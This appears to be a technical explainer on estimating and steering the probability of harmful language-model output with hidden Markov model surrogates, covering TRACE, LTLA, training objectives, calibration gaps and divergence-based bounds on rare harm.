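The score is the product of the token weights and represents the probability that the text is harmless. Classifiers of this form are called factorised. If every weight is 0 or 1, the classifier is a list of forbidden tokens. With weights in between, each suspicious token lowers the score further, so three tokens of weight 0.7 bring it down to 0.34. But the order of the tokens makes no difference, and a word has the same weight in a threat as in a harmless idiom. A long text can also score low even when it is harmless, since a hundred tokens of weight 0.99 give a score of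 only 0.37.

The product form fits the backward pass. Write w̄(z) for the average weight of a token written in hidden state z, and G_k(z) for the expected product of the next k weights when the current state is z. Then G₀(z) = 1 and

G_k(z) = the sum over z′ of q(z′ | z) × w̄(z′) × G_{k−1}(z′)

In the earlier two-state example, suppose the forbidden token has weight 0.1, the suggestive token 0.8 and every other token 1. The average weight is then 0.9971 in the safe state S and 0.9470 in the risky state R. With one token left, the expected product of the remaining tokens' weights from S is 0.9 × 0.9971 + 0.1 × 0.9470 = 0.9921. With three tokens left, it is 0.9692 from S and 0.9130 from R, and a belief of (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.9580. Multiplying this product by the weights of the tokens already written gives the expected score of the finished text.

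Without an automaton, the table has only one entry for each combination of hidden state and number of remaining tokens. As before, it does not depend on the prompt.

### A neural judge near one sampled text

Another option is to keep the neural judge and simplify it locally. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* uses a small auxiliary model to draft one continuation for each likely next token. It then builds a distribution over similar texts by letting each position vary independently, with probabilities that depend on the rest of the draft. Near the draft, it replaces the judge with a linear approximation built from the judge's score for the draft and the rate at which that score changes with the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network). The average of a linear function is easy to compute, so one call to the judge is enough to estimate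 the average score over all the similar texts.

The experiment used Llama-3.2 1B and 400 prompts, with ten continuations per prompt of up to 25 tokens each. Steering by these estimates cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 37.25% to 0.25%. Drawing several complete continuations and keeping the best-scoring one cut it to 2.75%. The experiment used the same classifier to steer the model and to score the results, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

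The estimate is much weaker as a measure of rare harm. If the draft is harmless, the texts near it may not include a harmful answer worded quite differently. A linear approximation can also give values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities.

### How much error a proxy adds

Let A be the harm event as the judge defines it and C the proxy event. Texts that both or neither contain contribute equally to the two probabilities, so only disagreements can make a difference:

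|p(A | x) − p(C | x)| ≤ the probability under p that judge and proxy disagree

Suppose the judge labels 1% of continuations harmful, a word list flags 2%, and 0.6% fall under both. The list misses 0.4% and raises false alarms on 1.4%, so the two disagree on 1.8% of continuations. Their probabilities differ by 1 percentage point because the misses and false alarms partly cancel. For graded scores, the gap between the two averages is at most the average absolute difference between the scores. Any gap between p(C | x) and the surrogate's q(C | x) is an additional source of error.

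The bound is of little use for rare harm unless the proxy and the judge disagree even more rarely. If they disagree on one text in a thousand, for example, the bound cannot show that harm has a probability of one in a million. Checking that disagreement is rare enough takes as many samples from the language model and as many verdicts from the judge as bounding the harm probability directly, so the proxy saves no work for a single prompt.

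An upper bound requires less than close agreement, because false alarms can only make it looser:

p(A | x) ≤ p(C | x) + the probability of harmful texts outside C

If C contains all harm, the last term is zero and any upper bound on p(C | x) also holds for p(A | x). One such event is "the answer is not on a fixed list of harmless refusals". An automaton can recognise this event, but the bound may be very loose. If a model gives a listed refusal 95% of the time, the bound cannot fall below 5%, even if all the other answers are harmless.

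A word list can also miss harmful answers that use paraphrases, code words, misspellings or another language, so p(C | x) may be close to zero while p(A | x) is large. Steering away from the list can make these missed answers more likely. If 90% of the answers to some prompt contain a listed phrase, ruling them out and rescaling the rest makes every other answer ten times as probable, including the harmful paraphrases.

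### Fitting the weights

TRACE needs a judge only while it fits the weights. Weng and colleagues generated continuations with GPT-2 Large from the training part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text, and subtracted each rating from 1 to get a non-toxicity score. They then chose the weights to minimise

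(log of the judge's non-toxicity score − the sum of log w(yᵢ))²

averaged over the texts. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this resembles an ordinary linear regression, and it takes ten seconds at most.

Toxic texts are rare, and the logarithm increases the loss for errors on them. If the classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a toxic text whose true non-toxicity is 0.1, the loss is (ln 5)², or 2.6. If it gives 0.5 to a mild text whose true score is 0.9, the loss is 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is 0.69 in both cases.

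Before fitting, Weng and colleagues also distort the judge's scores on purpose. They replace each score s with

s′ = σ(b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, and they set b = 10 and c = 3 for toxicity. This pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. A non-toxicity score of 0.6 becomes 0.999 and 0.5 becomes 0.95, but 0.4 becomes 0.26 and 0.2 becomes 0.00002. The clearer separation helps the regression find strong penalties for toxic tokens. But the expected score no longer estimates how harmless the judge would find the finished text. The sum over the HMM is still exact, only it is now an exact average of a distorted score.

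Even the best token weights fit toxicity poorly. Against the judge's scores, the factorised classifier had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. For political content, the losses were 0.0064 and 0.0003. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither attribute factorises fully over tokens, and the gap between the two classifiers is much wider for toxicity.

### Reweighting the next token

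At each step, TRACE multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by the expected score of the text if that token comes next, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Weng and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "It's a pain". The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. But "in" often leads to a rude phrase, so its expected score is 0.1, compared with 0.8 for "to". The products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "to" goes from a third as likely as "in" to nearly three times as likely.

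All candidate tokens follow the same text, so that text's weights cancel when the products are rescaled, but each candidate's own weight remains. A weight of zero therefore excludes a token, however poor the surrogate is.

Multiplying two classifiers' scores steers generation towards texts that satisfy both, assuming the attributes are independent given the text. Weng and colleagues used this method to steer GPT-2 Large towards continuations that were both political and non-toxic. The average political score rose from 0.169 to 0.344, about as much as with political steering alone, and the share of openings with at least one toxic sample fell from 0.257 to 0.027.

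The program can also apply the distorting transformation a second time during decoding, to the expected score. This exaggerates the differences between candidates. Strengthening this step lowers toxicity further without retraining, but makes the text less fluent.

Most of the computing time still goes to the language model. Weng and colleagues report that TRACE adds about 20% to decoding time, though an earlier version of their paper reported 10%.

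### Detoxification results

The main experiment used 10,000 test openings from RealToxicityPrompts for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each opening, Weng and colleagues drew 25 continuations and scored them with the Perspective API. The table gives the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text. The last column gives the number of distinct word pairs relative to length, a measure of variety.

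| Model and method | Average maximum toxicity | Share with a toxic sample | Perplexity | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, undistorted scores | 0.353 | 0.196 | 25.44 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, distorted in fitting | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, distorted in fitting and decoding | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
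| Gemma-2B, no steering | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 17.68 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 0.74 |

Steering works by this measure. With both distortions, the share of openings that led to a toxic sample fell by 94% from 0.254 for GPT-2 Large, while perplexity rose moderately. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report a fall from the same baseline to 0.015 with a later surrogate.

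DPO, or direct preference optimisation, retrains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. On GPT-2 Large it matched the 0.026 that TRACE reached with distortion in fitting only, but its text was much less varied. The entropy of its continuations, another measure of variety, was 39.5, compared with 52.1 for the original model and 52.5 for TRACE. Weng and colleagues therefore interpret DPO's low perplexity as a sign of repetition. The evidence on fluency is mixed, because DPO scored higher than TRACE (3.94 against 3.72) when GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of the Gemma-2B continuations from 1 to 5.

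TRACE also scores better than several older steering methods, but those comparisons are less reliable than the ones with DPO and the unsteered models. Weng and colleagues took the older results from papers published in 2021 and 2022. One of those methods, PPLM, has a toxic-sample share of 0.518, about twice that of GPT-2 Large with no steering. A detoxification method is unlikely to double toxicity, so the scoring service may have changed since those papers were published.

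The Perspective API supplied both the training and test scores, so the test mainly shows that TRACE lowers the score it was built to lower. In a partly independent check, GPT-4o-mini rated Gemma-2B's non-toxicity at 4.39 without steering and 4.69 with TRACE, a modest improvement.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare harm on any one prompt. If every prompt had the same risk, a 0.254 share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples would mean that about 1.2% of individual continuations were toxic, and a 0.016 share would mean about 0.06%. But prompts differ, and 25 harmless samples from one prompt show only that its rate of toxic continuations is probably below 11%.

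### Why steering can work with wrong probabilities

Steering depends on the ratios between candidates' expected scores. If two candidates have scores of 0.1 and 0.8, dividing both by ten leaves the steered probabilities the same, but the implied risk after the better candidate (one minus its score) rises from 20% to 92%. A surrogate can therefore steer well even when its risk estimates are far from the truth.

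Distorting the scores improves the steering. With undistorted scores, TRACE lowered the share of openings with a toxic sample only from 0.254 to 0.196, about a quarter of the reduction it achieved with distorted scores. This does not necessarily mean that the surrogate was bad, because even perfect steering by undistorted scores would leave a good deal of toxic text. Such steering scales each text's probability in proportion to its non-toxicity, so a text with a toxicity of 0.6, and thus a non-toxicity of 0.4, would keep at least 40% of its original probability. Distorting the scores removes more of these texts, but it replaces the judge's estimates with much more extreme numbers.

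The accuracy of the HMM also matters, though perhaps not very much. Weng and colleagues found that toxicity fell as the HMM's fit to GPT-2 Large improved during training. But in an earlier version of their paper, fitting an HMM to one million samples from Gemma-2B instead of ten million raised the share of openings with a toxic sample only from 0.02 to 0.03. Steering with the token weights alone, without looking ahead, would show how much of the reduction in toxicity depends on the HMM.

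Low toxicity after steering is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate's risk values are right. A direct test would check the surrogate's calibration on text the language model writes without steering.

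## How is a surrogate fitted, and how far are its probabilities from the language model's?

Researchers fit a surrogate by a process they call distillation. A program draws millions of short texts from the language model, then adjusts the surrogate's tables to make those texts as probable as possible under the surrogate. The fitting does not use the harm event.

### Maximum likelihood

The standard method, maximum likelihood, maximises the average of log q(y) over the sampled texts y. Zhang, Dang and colleagues explain why this brings the surrogate q closer to the language model p. The KL divergence from p to q is the difference between two averages over texts drawn from p:

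KL(p‖q) = the average of log p(y) − the average of log q(y)

The first average does not depend on the surrogate, so any increase in the second lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The classic algorithm for fitting an HMM is expectation-maximisation, or EM. The hidden state that produced each token is unknown, so EM uses fractional counts. Suppose the current tables imply, given the whole text, that one token came from state S with probability 0.7 and from state R with probability 0.3. The program adds 0.7 to S's count for that token and 0.3 to R's. It counts the moves between neighbouring states in the same way. It then divides each count by the total for its state to get new tables, and repeats the process with them. On a fixed set of texts, no round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the process can stop at tables that are better than similar ones without being the best possible.

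The surrogate can instead be fitted by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used it and found that a carefully tuned plain HMM did at least as well as one fitted with a more elaborate technique from earlier work. They suspect that plain HMMs are sensitive to the optimiser's settings, so a poor fit may partly reflect poor tuning.

Maximum likelihood gives almost no weight to rare harmful texts. Suppose one text in a million is harmful, and the surrogate makes each of those texts a thousand times too improbable. Its total harm probability is then also a thousand times too low, but its average log-likelihood falls by only 10⁻⁶ × ln 1000, or about 0.000007. The surrogates discussed below have an average log-likelihood of around −195 for a 32-token text. Ten million sampled texts would also contain only about ten harmful ones to learn from.

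The texts sampled to fit the surrogate may also differ from the texts whose risk we want to know. Weng and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 Large without a prompt, then used the surrogate on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. During steering they also used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Yidou-Weng and colleagues matched the prompts more closely, because their detoxification surrogate learned from continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts training prompts. But in a separate experiment on image captions, they fitted the surrogate to text drawn at temperature 0.8 and steered at temperature 1.0.

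### How large the surrogates are

The largest published surrogate of this kind for a general text model seems to be the one that Zhang, Kung and colleagues built for their system Ctrl-G. It has about two billion parameters and imitates TULU2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The team trained TULU2-7B further on 3,000 story-writing examples before sampling from it.

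| Work | Language model | Hidden states | Entries in the transition table | Sampled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Dang and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, adapted to one task | 4,096 | 17 million | 8 million (40 rounds of 200,000) |
| Zhang, Kung and colleagues | TULU2-7B | 32,768 | 1.1 billion | 5 million |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, Gemma-2B | 4,096 | 17 million | 10 million each |

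Drawing the texts can take longer than fitting the tables. For TRACE's GPT-2 Large surrogate, drawing the texts took about 18 hours on a single graphics card and fitting took about two.

Weng and colleagues compared two surrogates for Gemma-2B, and their results suggest that more data helps only slightly. Using ten million texts instead of one million lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.195 to 0.189 but raised the perplexity of the steered text from 16.8 to 17.7. These figures do not measure how much closer the larger sample brought the surrogate's probabilities to Gemma's.

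### At most log h bits about the past

In an HMM, the earlier text can influence the later text only through the current hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how much mutual information any such surrogate can convey between the two. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

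Write X for the text so far, Y for the continuation and Z for the hidden state between them. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ h

The first step holds because Z cannot pass on more information about X than it contains. The second holds because the information in Z about anything is at most H(Z), the uncertainty about Z. H(Z) is at most log₂ h, which it reaches when all h states are equally likely. So the continuation can carry at most 12 bits of information about its context with 4,096 states, and at most 15 bits with 32,768.

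Suppose a prompt contains a random six-digit code and the language model reliably repeats it in the answer. There are a million possible codes, so the repetition carries about 20 bits of information. A surrogate with 32,768 states can't match this, because whatever its tables contain, the probability it gives to the correct code, averaged over all codes, is at most 32,768 divided by a million, or 3.3%. Getting every code right would take a million states. Each extra bit doubles the number of states needed, which quadruples the size of the transition table.

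The limit is less damaging for a single harm event. Whether a text ends up harmful is a yes-or-no outcome that carries at most one bit, so in principle a few hidden states could track it. But maximum likelihood fitting will use the available states for whatever best predicts ordinary text, such as grammar and common topics. Those states will track the harm event only if it depends on the same things.

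### Cheaper tables for more states

One way to raise the limit is to restrict the form of the tables so that more states become practical. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried Monarch matrices, which replace one large table with two sparse ones. For example, we can arrange 16,384 states in a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns. A move between states then has two steps, one within a column and one within a row. Every state can still lead to every other, but the two sparse tables have about four million nonzero entries in total, compared with 268 million entries in an unrestricted table. However, the sparse tables can represent only certain combinations of transition probabilities.

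With h states, the number of transition parameters grows with h^1.5 instead of h². This made it possible to use 152,100 states for the image-captioning model, Qwen2-VL-2B. An unrestricted transition table for that many states would have 23 billion entries. But the limit on information rises only to about 17 bits.

A Monarch HMM with 16,384 states did not predict GPT-2 Large's continuations significantly better than an ordinary HMM with 1,024, although its hidden state can carry up to 14 bits instead of 10. The two models need roughly the same amount of computation. At these sizes, the number of states may not be the main obstacle, or the Monarch HMM's restricted tables may cancel the benefit of having more states.

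### Coach and employee

The HMM fails to distinguish a fired coach from a fired employee, which suggests a problem other than the number of states. Distinguishing two cases takes only one bit, and the hidden state of a surrogate with thousands of states can hold far more than that.

The difficulty is that the HMM updates its belief at each of the three ordinary words, "after just one", between the informative word and the prediction. To preserve the difference, it would need separate states for writing "after" in a text about sport and "after" in a text about an office, and the same for "just" and "one". Since those words are about equally likely in both settings, separate states would improve the likelihood only later in the text. Fitting may therefore merge the states and lose the information about the coach.

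As a remedy, Yidou-Weng and colleagues propose Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), which computes the belief from the language model's internal state, because that state still reflects the whole text. GPT-2 Large represents the text so far as a list of 1,280 numbers. LTLA multiplies this list by a fitted matrix, adds a constant for each hidden state, and converts the results into probabilities that total 1. These probabilities replace the belief from the forward pass.

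Fitting the new matrix starts by cutting each sampled text at a random point. GPT-2 Large, which stays fixed, processes the first part. Gradient descent then adjusts the matrix and the HMM's tables together to make the second part more probable.

Steering requires a risk value for each possible next token. LTLA computes the belief once, before the next token, and updates it for all the candidates with a single ordinary HMM step, because running the language model once for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. LTLA adds 14% to decoding time.

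### What better context buys

Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured the surrogate's perplexity on GPT-2 Large's continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 100 means the surrogate is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. LTLA lowered perplexity by 10–15% overall, for every number of hidden states they tried, and by 60% for the next token alone.

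The overall gain is about 0.15 to 0.23 bits per token, while the gain for the next token is about 1.3 bits. An improvement of this size with no extra states shows that ordinary HMMs lose useful information well before they reach the log h limit. But the benefit fades within a few tokens, because after the first step the HMM alone carries the context forward. A risk value for the next 32 tokens depends mostly on the tokens after the benefit has faded.

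Adding a trainable layer to LTLA or retraining GPT-2 as part of the surrogate lowered perplexity further but took more computation. The log h limit still applies in both cases because it holds for any way of choosing the belief.

The effect on detoxification was small. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation was 0.015 with LTLA and 0.016 with a standard HMM, and the average maximum toxicity was 0.152 against 0.163. If the test used the same 10,000 openings as TRACE, the first difference amounts to about ten openings, which is within the range of chance. Part of the reason may be that LTLA improves the next-token prediction most, and steering already takes that prediction from the language model. (The text of the LTLA paper describes the starting value of 0.254 as average toxicity in one place and maximum toxicity in another. In TRACE's table, and in the LTLA paper's own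 appendix, it is the probability of at least one toxic sample.)

The gain was clearer on CommonGen, a test where the model must write a sentence containing several given words. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, rose from 0.290 with a standard HMM to 0.321 with LTLA. Both methods included all the required words every time, so the better surrogate improved only the quality of the sentences.

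### Fitting the surrogate for its job

All these surrogates are fitted for high likelihood, and some evidence supports that choice. Zhang, Dang and colleagues generated CommonGen sentences with an HMM saved at different points during fitting, and the BLEU score rose along with the likelihood. But *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three training objectives on TRACE's detoxification task and found that the surrogate with the best likelihood can produce the worst text. (TPM stands for tractable probabilistic model, the general term for such surrogates.)

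The first is maximum likelihood, which they tested with EM and gradient descent. For EM, they used the 4,096-state surrogate that TRACE's developers released.

The second reverses the direction of the KL divergence. It maximises

−KL(q‖p) + β × H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the surrogate, a measure of how varied its texts are. Here the program draws texts from the surrogate and asks the language model for their probabilities. It then makes a text more likely if the language model rates it highly and less likely if it does not. The ordinary divergence, KL(p‖q), penalises a surrogate for missing texts that the language model writes. The reverse divergence penalises it for writing texts that the language model would not. On its own, it can reward a surrogate that writes only a few safe favourites, and the entropy term, with β set at 0.3, works against this. Liu and colleagues started from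 the EM surrogate and adjusted it with the new objective.

The third objective uses texts from GPT-2 Large along with the log-probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to them. It minimises the average of

(log q(y) − log p(y))²

which penalises a probability that is too high as much as one that is too low. Maximum likelihood only ever rewards a higher probability for the sampled texts.

Liu and colleagues then varied α, the strength of steering, which is the multiplier b in TRACE's transformation of the expected score during decoding. They used no shift, so α = 1 leaves the score unchanged and larger values exaggerate it. As α rose from 1 to 5, the perplexity of the steered text rose from 36.7 to 206.6 with the EM surrogate, and from 38.0 to 656.7 with a 2,048-state surrogate fitted by maximum likelihood using gradient descent. At α = 3, perplexity was only 27.5 with the reverse-KL surrogate and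 26.5 with the squared-error surrogate, and both had competitive toxicity scores.

These strengths are well above those in the original use of TRACE, where the corresponding multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8, so the collapse at α = 5 does not undermine TRACE's published results. The baseline is also uncertain. At α = 1, Liu and colleagues obtained the same average maximum toxicity as Weng and colleagues, 0.187, but a perplexity of 36.7 instead of 27.5. The two papers may average perplexity differently.

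### The best likelihood with the worst fluency

Liu and colleagues also fitted surrogates that all had 512 hidden states, to separate the effect of the objective from that of size. The table gives the average log-likelihood on held-out text, the reverse KL divergence, and the average maximum toxicity and perplexity of the steered text.

| Training objective | Log-likelihood | Reverse KL | Toxicity | Perplexity |
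|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, EM | −6.09 | 1.60 | 0.149 | 7,355 |
| Maximum likelihood, gradient descent | −6.11 | 1.65 | 0.147 | 55.7 |
| Reverse KL | −6.76 | 1.40 | 0.158 | 29.4 |
| Reverse KL, higher-entropy version | −6.85 | 1.72 | 0.151 | 26.8 |
| Squared error | −6.12 | 1.56 | 0.153 | 27.3 |

The EM surrogate has the best likelihood but produces by far the least fluent text. Its mean perplexity of 7,355 may exaggerate the problem, because a few texts with enormous perplexities can greatly raise a mean. Comparing gradient descent on the likelihood with gradient descent on the squared error is more informative. The resulting log-likelihoods differ by only 0.01, yet one method gives a perplexity of 55.7 and the other 27.3. Reverse KL doesn't predict fluency any better, since the most fluent text came from the surrogate with the highest reverse KL divergence.

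This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang, Dang and colleagues. Within a single training run, likelihood starts low and improves a lot, and the text improves with it. When several surrogates have nearly the same likelihood, other properties matter more.

The table also shows roughly how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the language model's. The log-likelihoods and divergences must be averages per token, because a log-likelihood of −6.09 would be implausibly high for a whole 32-token text. A reverse KL divergence of 1.60 per token adds up to about 51 over 32 tokens, so the EM surrogate typically assigns a text it generates about e⁵¹, or 10²², times the probability that GPT-2 Large assigns. For the surrogate with the lowest reverse divergence, 1.40, the factor is still about 10¹⁹.

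Errors of this size on single texts can lead to smaller errors on events, because a surrogate can give too much probability to some texts in the event and too little to others. An HMM with a single hidden state is an extreme example. Fitted by maximum likelihood, it gives each token its average frequency in the sampled texts. If a forbidden token makes up 0.1% of the language model's tokens, the surrogate gives it a probability of 0.1%, which is right on average. But that probability is the same after every prompt, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

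### The end-of-text trap

Liu and colleagues trace many of the failures to "traps", hidden states that the HMM tends to stay in once it enters them. The most extreme trap repeats the end-of-text token with probability 1. Surrogates for texts of varying length include such a state by design.

For each hidden state, Liu and colleagues computed the expected non-toxicity score of the next 32 tokens. In the EM surrogate, the score is 1.000 for the end-of-text state and 0.069 for the average state. If we ignore the tokens already written, steering therefore multiplies the odds of stopping, relative to continuing from an average state, by about 14. Raising α increases this factor to about 2,500 at α = 3 and 450,000 at α = 5. The language model may give stopping a very low probability, but a factor this large can easily outweigh it.

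With the squared-error surrogate, the highest score of any state is 0.167 and the average is 0.058. The same calculation gives a factor of at most 3 at α = 1 and 34 at α = 3. This surrogate also has states that tend to repeat. One of them, which emits fragments of non-English characters, repeats with probability 0.961, but its score is only 0.064, so steering should barely favour it.

The outputs fit this explanation. With the EM surrogate, 6.45% of the steered texts had three words or fewer, compared with 0.34% for reverse KL and 0.47% for squared error. Texts containing only the end-of-text token fell from 1.33% to about 0.33%, and texts with a perplexity above 200 fell from 0.86% to less than 0.25%. Liu and colleagues do not give the corresponding rates for GPT-2 Large without steering, so we don't know how many of the remaining short texts are due to the surrogate.

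A score of 1 for a finished text is correct, because a text that has ended cannot become toxic, but the scores of the other states are far too low. Scaling every candidate's score by the same factor would not affect steering, but the end-of-text token's score is not scaled down with the rest, so steering favors that token too much. The squared-error surrogate avoids this by giving even finished texts a score of at most 0.167, which improves steering but is wrong as a probability.

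### Scores that are not probabilities

The four main surrogates have average scores per hidden state between 0.055 and 0.071, which are hard to reconcile with the text that GPT-2 Large writes. On RealToxicityPrompts, the highest toxicity among 25 continuations averages 0.385, so the average non-toxicity of a single continuation must be at least 0.615, about ten times the surrogates' average scores.

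The comparison is rough, partly because the average counts all hidden states equally, even those the HMM rarely uses. Weighting them by use would probably change little, apart from the end-of-text state, because the standard deviation across the EM surrogate's states is only 0.020. The token weights also come from a classifier like TRACE's, which learns from deliberately distorted scores. But that distortion raises a non-toxicity of 0.6 to 0.999, so it should push the average for ordinary text towards 1.

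A more likely cause is that the score is a product of token weights. If the average weight is 0.92, a 32-token text scores 0.92³², or about 0.07. The regression that fits the weights penalises mistakes on toxic texts so heavily that it may give many harmless tokens weights slightly below 1. This part of the error comes from the proxy, so it would remain even if the HMM matched the language model perfectly. Steering works anyway, so it does not depend on scores being accurate in absolute terms.

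Other changes in the scores come from the HMM alone. During the reverse-KL training of the 4,096-state surrogate, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of token weights throughout and recorded an average score of 0.067 after the first epoch, 0.058 after the fifth, 0.040 after the tenth and 0.0013 after the hundredth. The score fell about fifty-fold although GPT-2 Large did not change. They regard the surrogates from epochs 5 to 10 as reasonably calibrated, although the average score falls by about 30% between those two points.

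They use "calibrated" to mean that the scores of different hidden states are not too extreme relative to one another. They judged this from the surrogate itself and chose the fifth epoch accordingly. This is a sensible way to choose a surrogate for steering, but it doesn't test calibration in the usual sense, which would require comparing the scores with how often the language model's texts are toxic.

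### The missing calibration test

Zhang, Kung and colleagues conclude that q(A | text so far) is close to p(A | text so far) for language models with billions of parameters, because Ctrl-G's text satisfied the required constraints 100% of the time and human raters liked it. Satisfying the constraints does not require accurate probabilities, because any token that makes the constraint impossible gets a probability of zero. They note that replacing every nonzero probability with 1 would still enforce the constraint, though the text would be clumsier. The ratings are better evidence, but Ctrl-G generated 128 versions of each text and kept the one with the highest probability under the language model, which can hide a good deal of bad guidance.

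A direct test would use an event that an automaton can check, such as a listed phrase appearing within 32 tokens, so that the proxy adds no error. The surrogate would compute a risk value for each of many prefixes (prompts or partial answers). The language model would then generate many continuations of each prefix, without steering and at the decoding settings the surrogate is meant to describe, and a program would count how many contain the phrase.

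The surrogate's probabilities can be compared with the language model's by risk level, which tests whether the surrogate is calibrated, or by prefix, which is a stricter test. Suppose that half of the prefixes with a risk value of 1% have a true probability of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%. The average is 1%, so the surrogate is perfectly calibrated at that risk level, but it overstates the risk tenfold for the first half and understates it by nearly a factor of two for the second.

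The test by prefix needs as many samples per prefix as estimating that prefix's harm probability directly, so it is practical only for fairly common events. The test by risk level can pool samples across prefixes, so even at a risk of one in a million, 10,000 continuations of each of 10,000 prefixes would give a typical error of about 10%.

For a horizon of one token, the test needs no sampling. The language model gives the exact probability that the next token is the forbidden one, which can be compared with the surrogate's probability on any number of prefixes. A surrogate that is accurate at one token may still be inaccurate at 32, but LTLA's large improvement in next-token perplexity suggests that standard HMMs could have large errors even at one token.

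A brief literature search in September 2026 found no published version of the sampling test. The closest result was the guarantee by Sun and Meel, which covers every point in a text simultaneously but applies only to the HMM's own probabilities.

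## How wrong can a bound be when the surrogate is wrong?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a surrogate's risk values match the language model's, so any guarantee has to come from a more general measure of how close the two models are. Several classical inequalities turn that measure into a bound on p(A). They hold for every event, so applying them requires no harmful examples or verdicts from a judge.

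We can compare them on a single case. Suppose that, for some prompt, the surrogate gives a harm probability of q(A) = 0.000001, or one in a million, and the language model writes without steering. We want to know how large p(A) could be. We assume the proxy event matches the judge's verdict exactly, so all the error comes from the surrogate. Divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

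### Adding an error to the surrogate's answer

The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all texts y. Both models' probabilities add up to 1, so the total amount by which p exceeds q on some texts equals the total by which it falls short on others, and each total is the distance. No event can gain more than the whole excess, so

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ the total variation distance

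This distance is also a sum over too many texts to compute, but by Pinsker's inequality it is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2). Suppose the KL divergence is 0.01 nats for the whole text, a far better fit than any surrogate in the literature achieves. The distance is then at most 0.07, so p(A) could be as high as 7%, or 70,000 times the surrogate's figure.

Pinsker's inequality is so weak here because it allows the same error for every event. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, it allows an error of 0.07. That is about right for an event with q(A) = 0.5, whose true probability could be 0.57. But raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 7% takes a divergence of at least 0.72 nats.

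When the surrogate fits so poorly that the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the total variation distance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points this out and gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as a sharper alternative in that range. This inequality limits the distance to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

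### Using the fact that harm is rare

A much better bound comes from looking only at the event. Suppose we label each text harmful or harmless and then throw the text away. Each model is reduced to a yes-or-no distribution, with probability p(A) or q(A) of "harmful". Discarding information can't increase the divergence between two distributions, a fact known as the data processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a whole family of divergences. For the KL divergence, it follows from splitting the total into three parts:

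KL(p‖q) = kl(p(A)‖q(A)) + p(A) × (the divergence among harmful texts) + (1 − p(A)) × (the divergence among harmless texts)

Here kl is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The other two parts are never negative, so kl(p(A)‖q(A)) ≤ KL(p‖q). The limit on p(A) is the largest value that satisfies this inequality. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, no formula gives that value directly, but a computer can find it numerically. For q(A) = 0.000001 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is about 0.0016. This is 45 times tighter than the limit from Pinsker's inequality, but still about 1,600 times q(A).

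No argument that uses only q(A) and the KL divergence can give a better bound, because a language model can reach this one. One such model writes a harmless text with probability 0.9984 and a harmful text with probability 0.0016, choosing within each group in the proportions that q assigns. It differs from the surrogate only in the total probability of harmful text, so the whole divergence of 0.01 nats comes from the difference between p(A) and q(A).

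Even one added harmful text can make the surrogate's harm probability far too low. The fitted surrogates give a typical 32-token text a probability of about e⁻¹⁹⁵. If the language model gives one harmful text that is this improbable under q an extra probability of 0.000054, and otherwise follows q exactly, the divergence is again 0.01 nats, but the harm probability is about 55 times the surrogate's.

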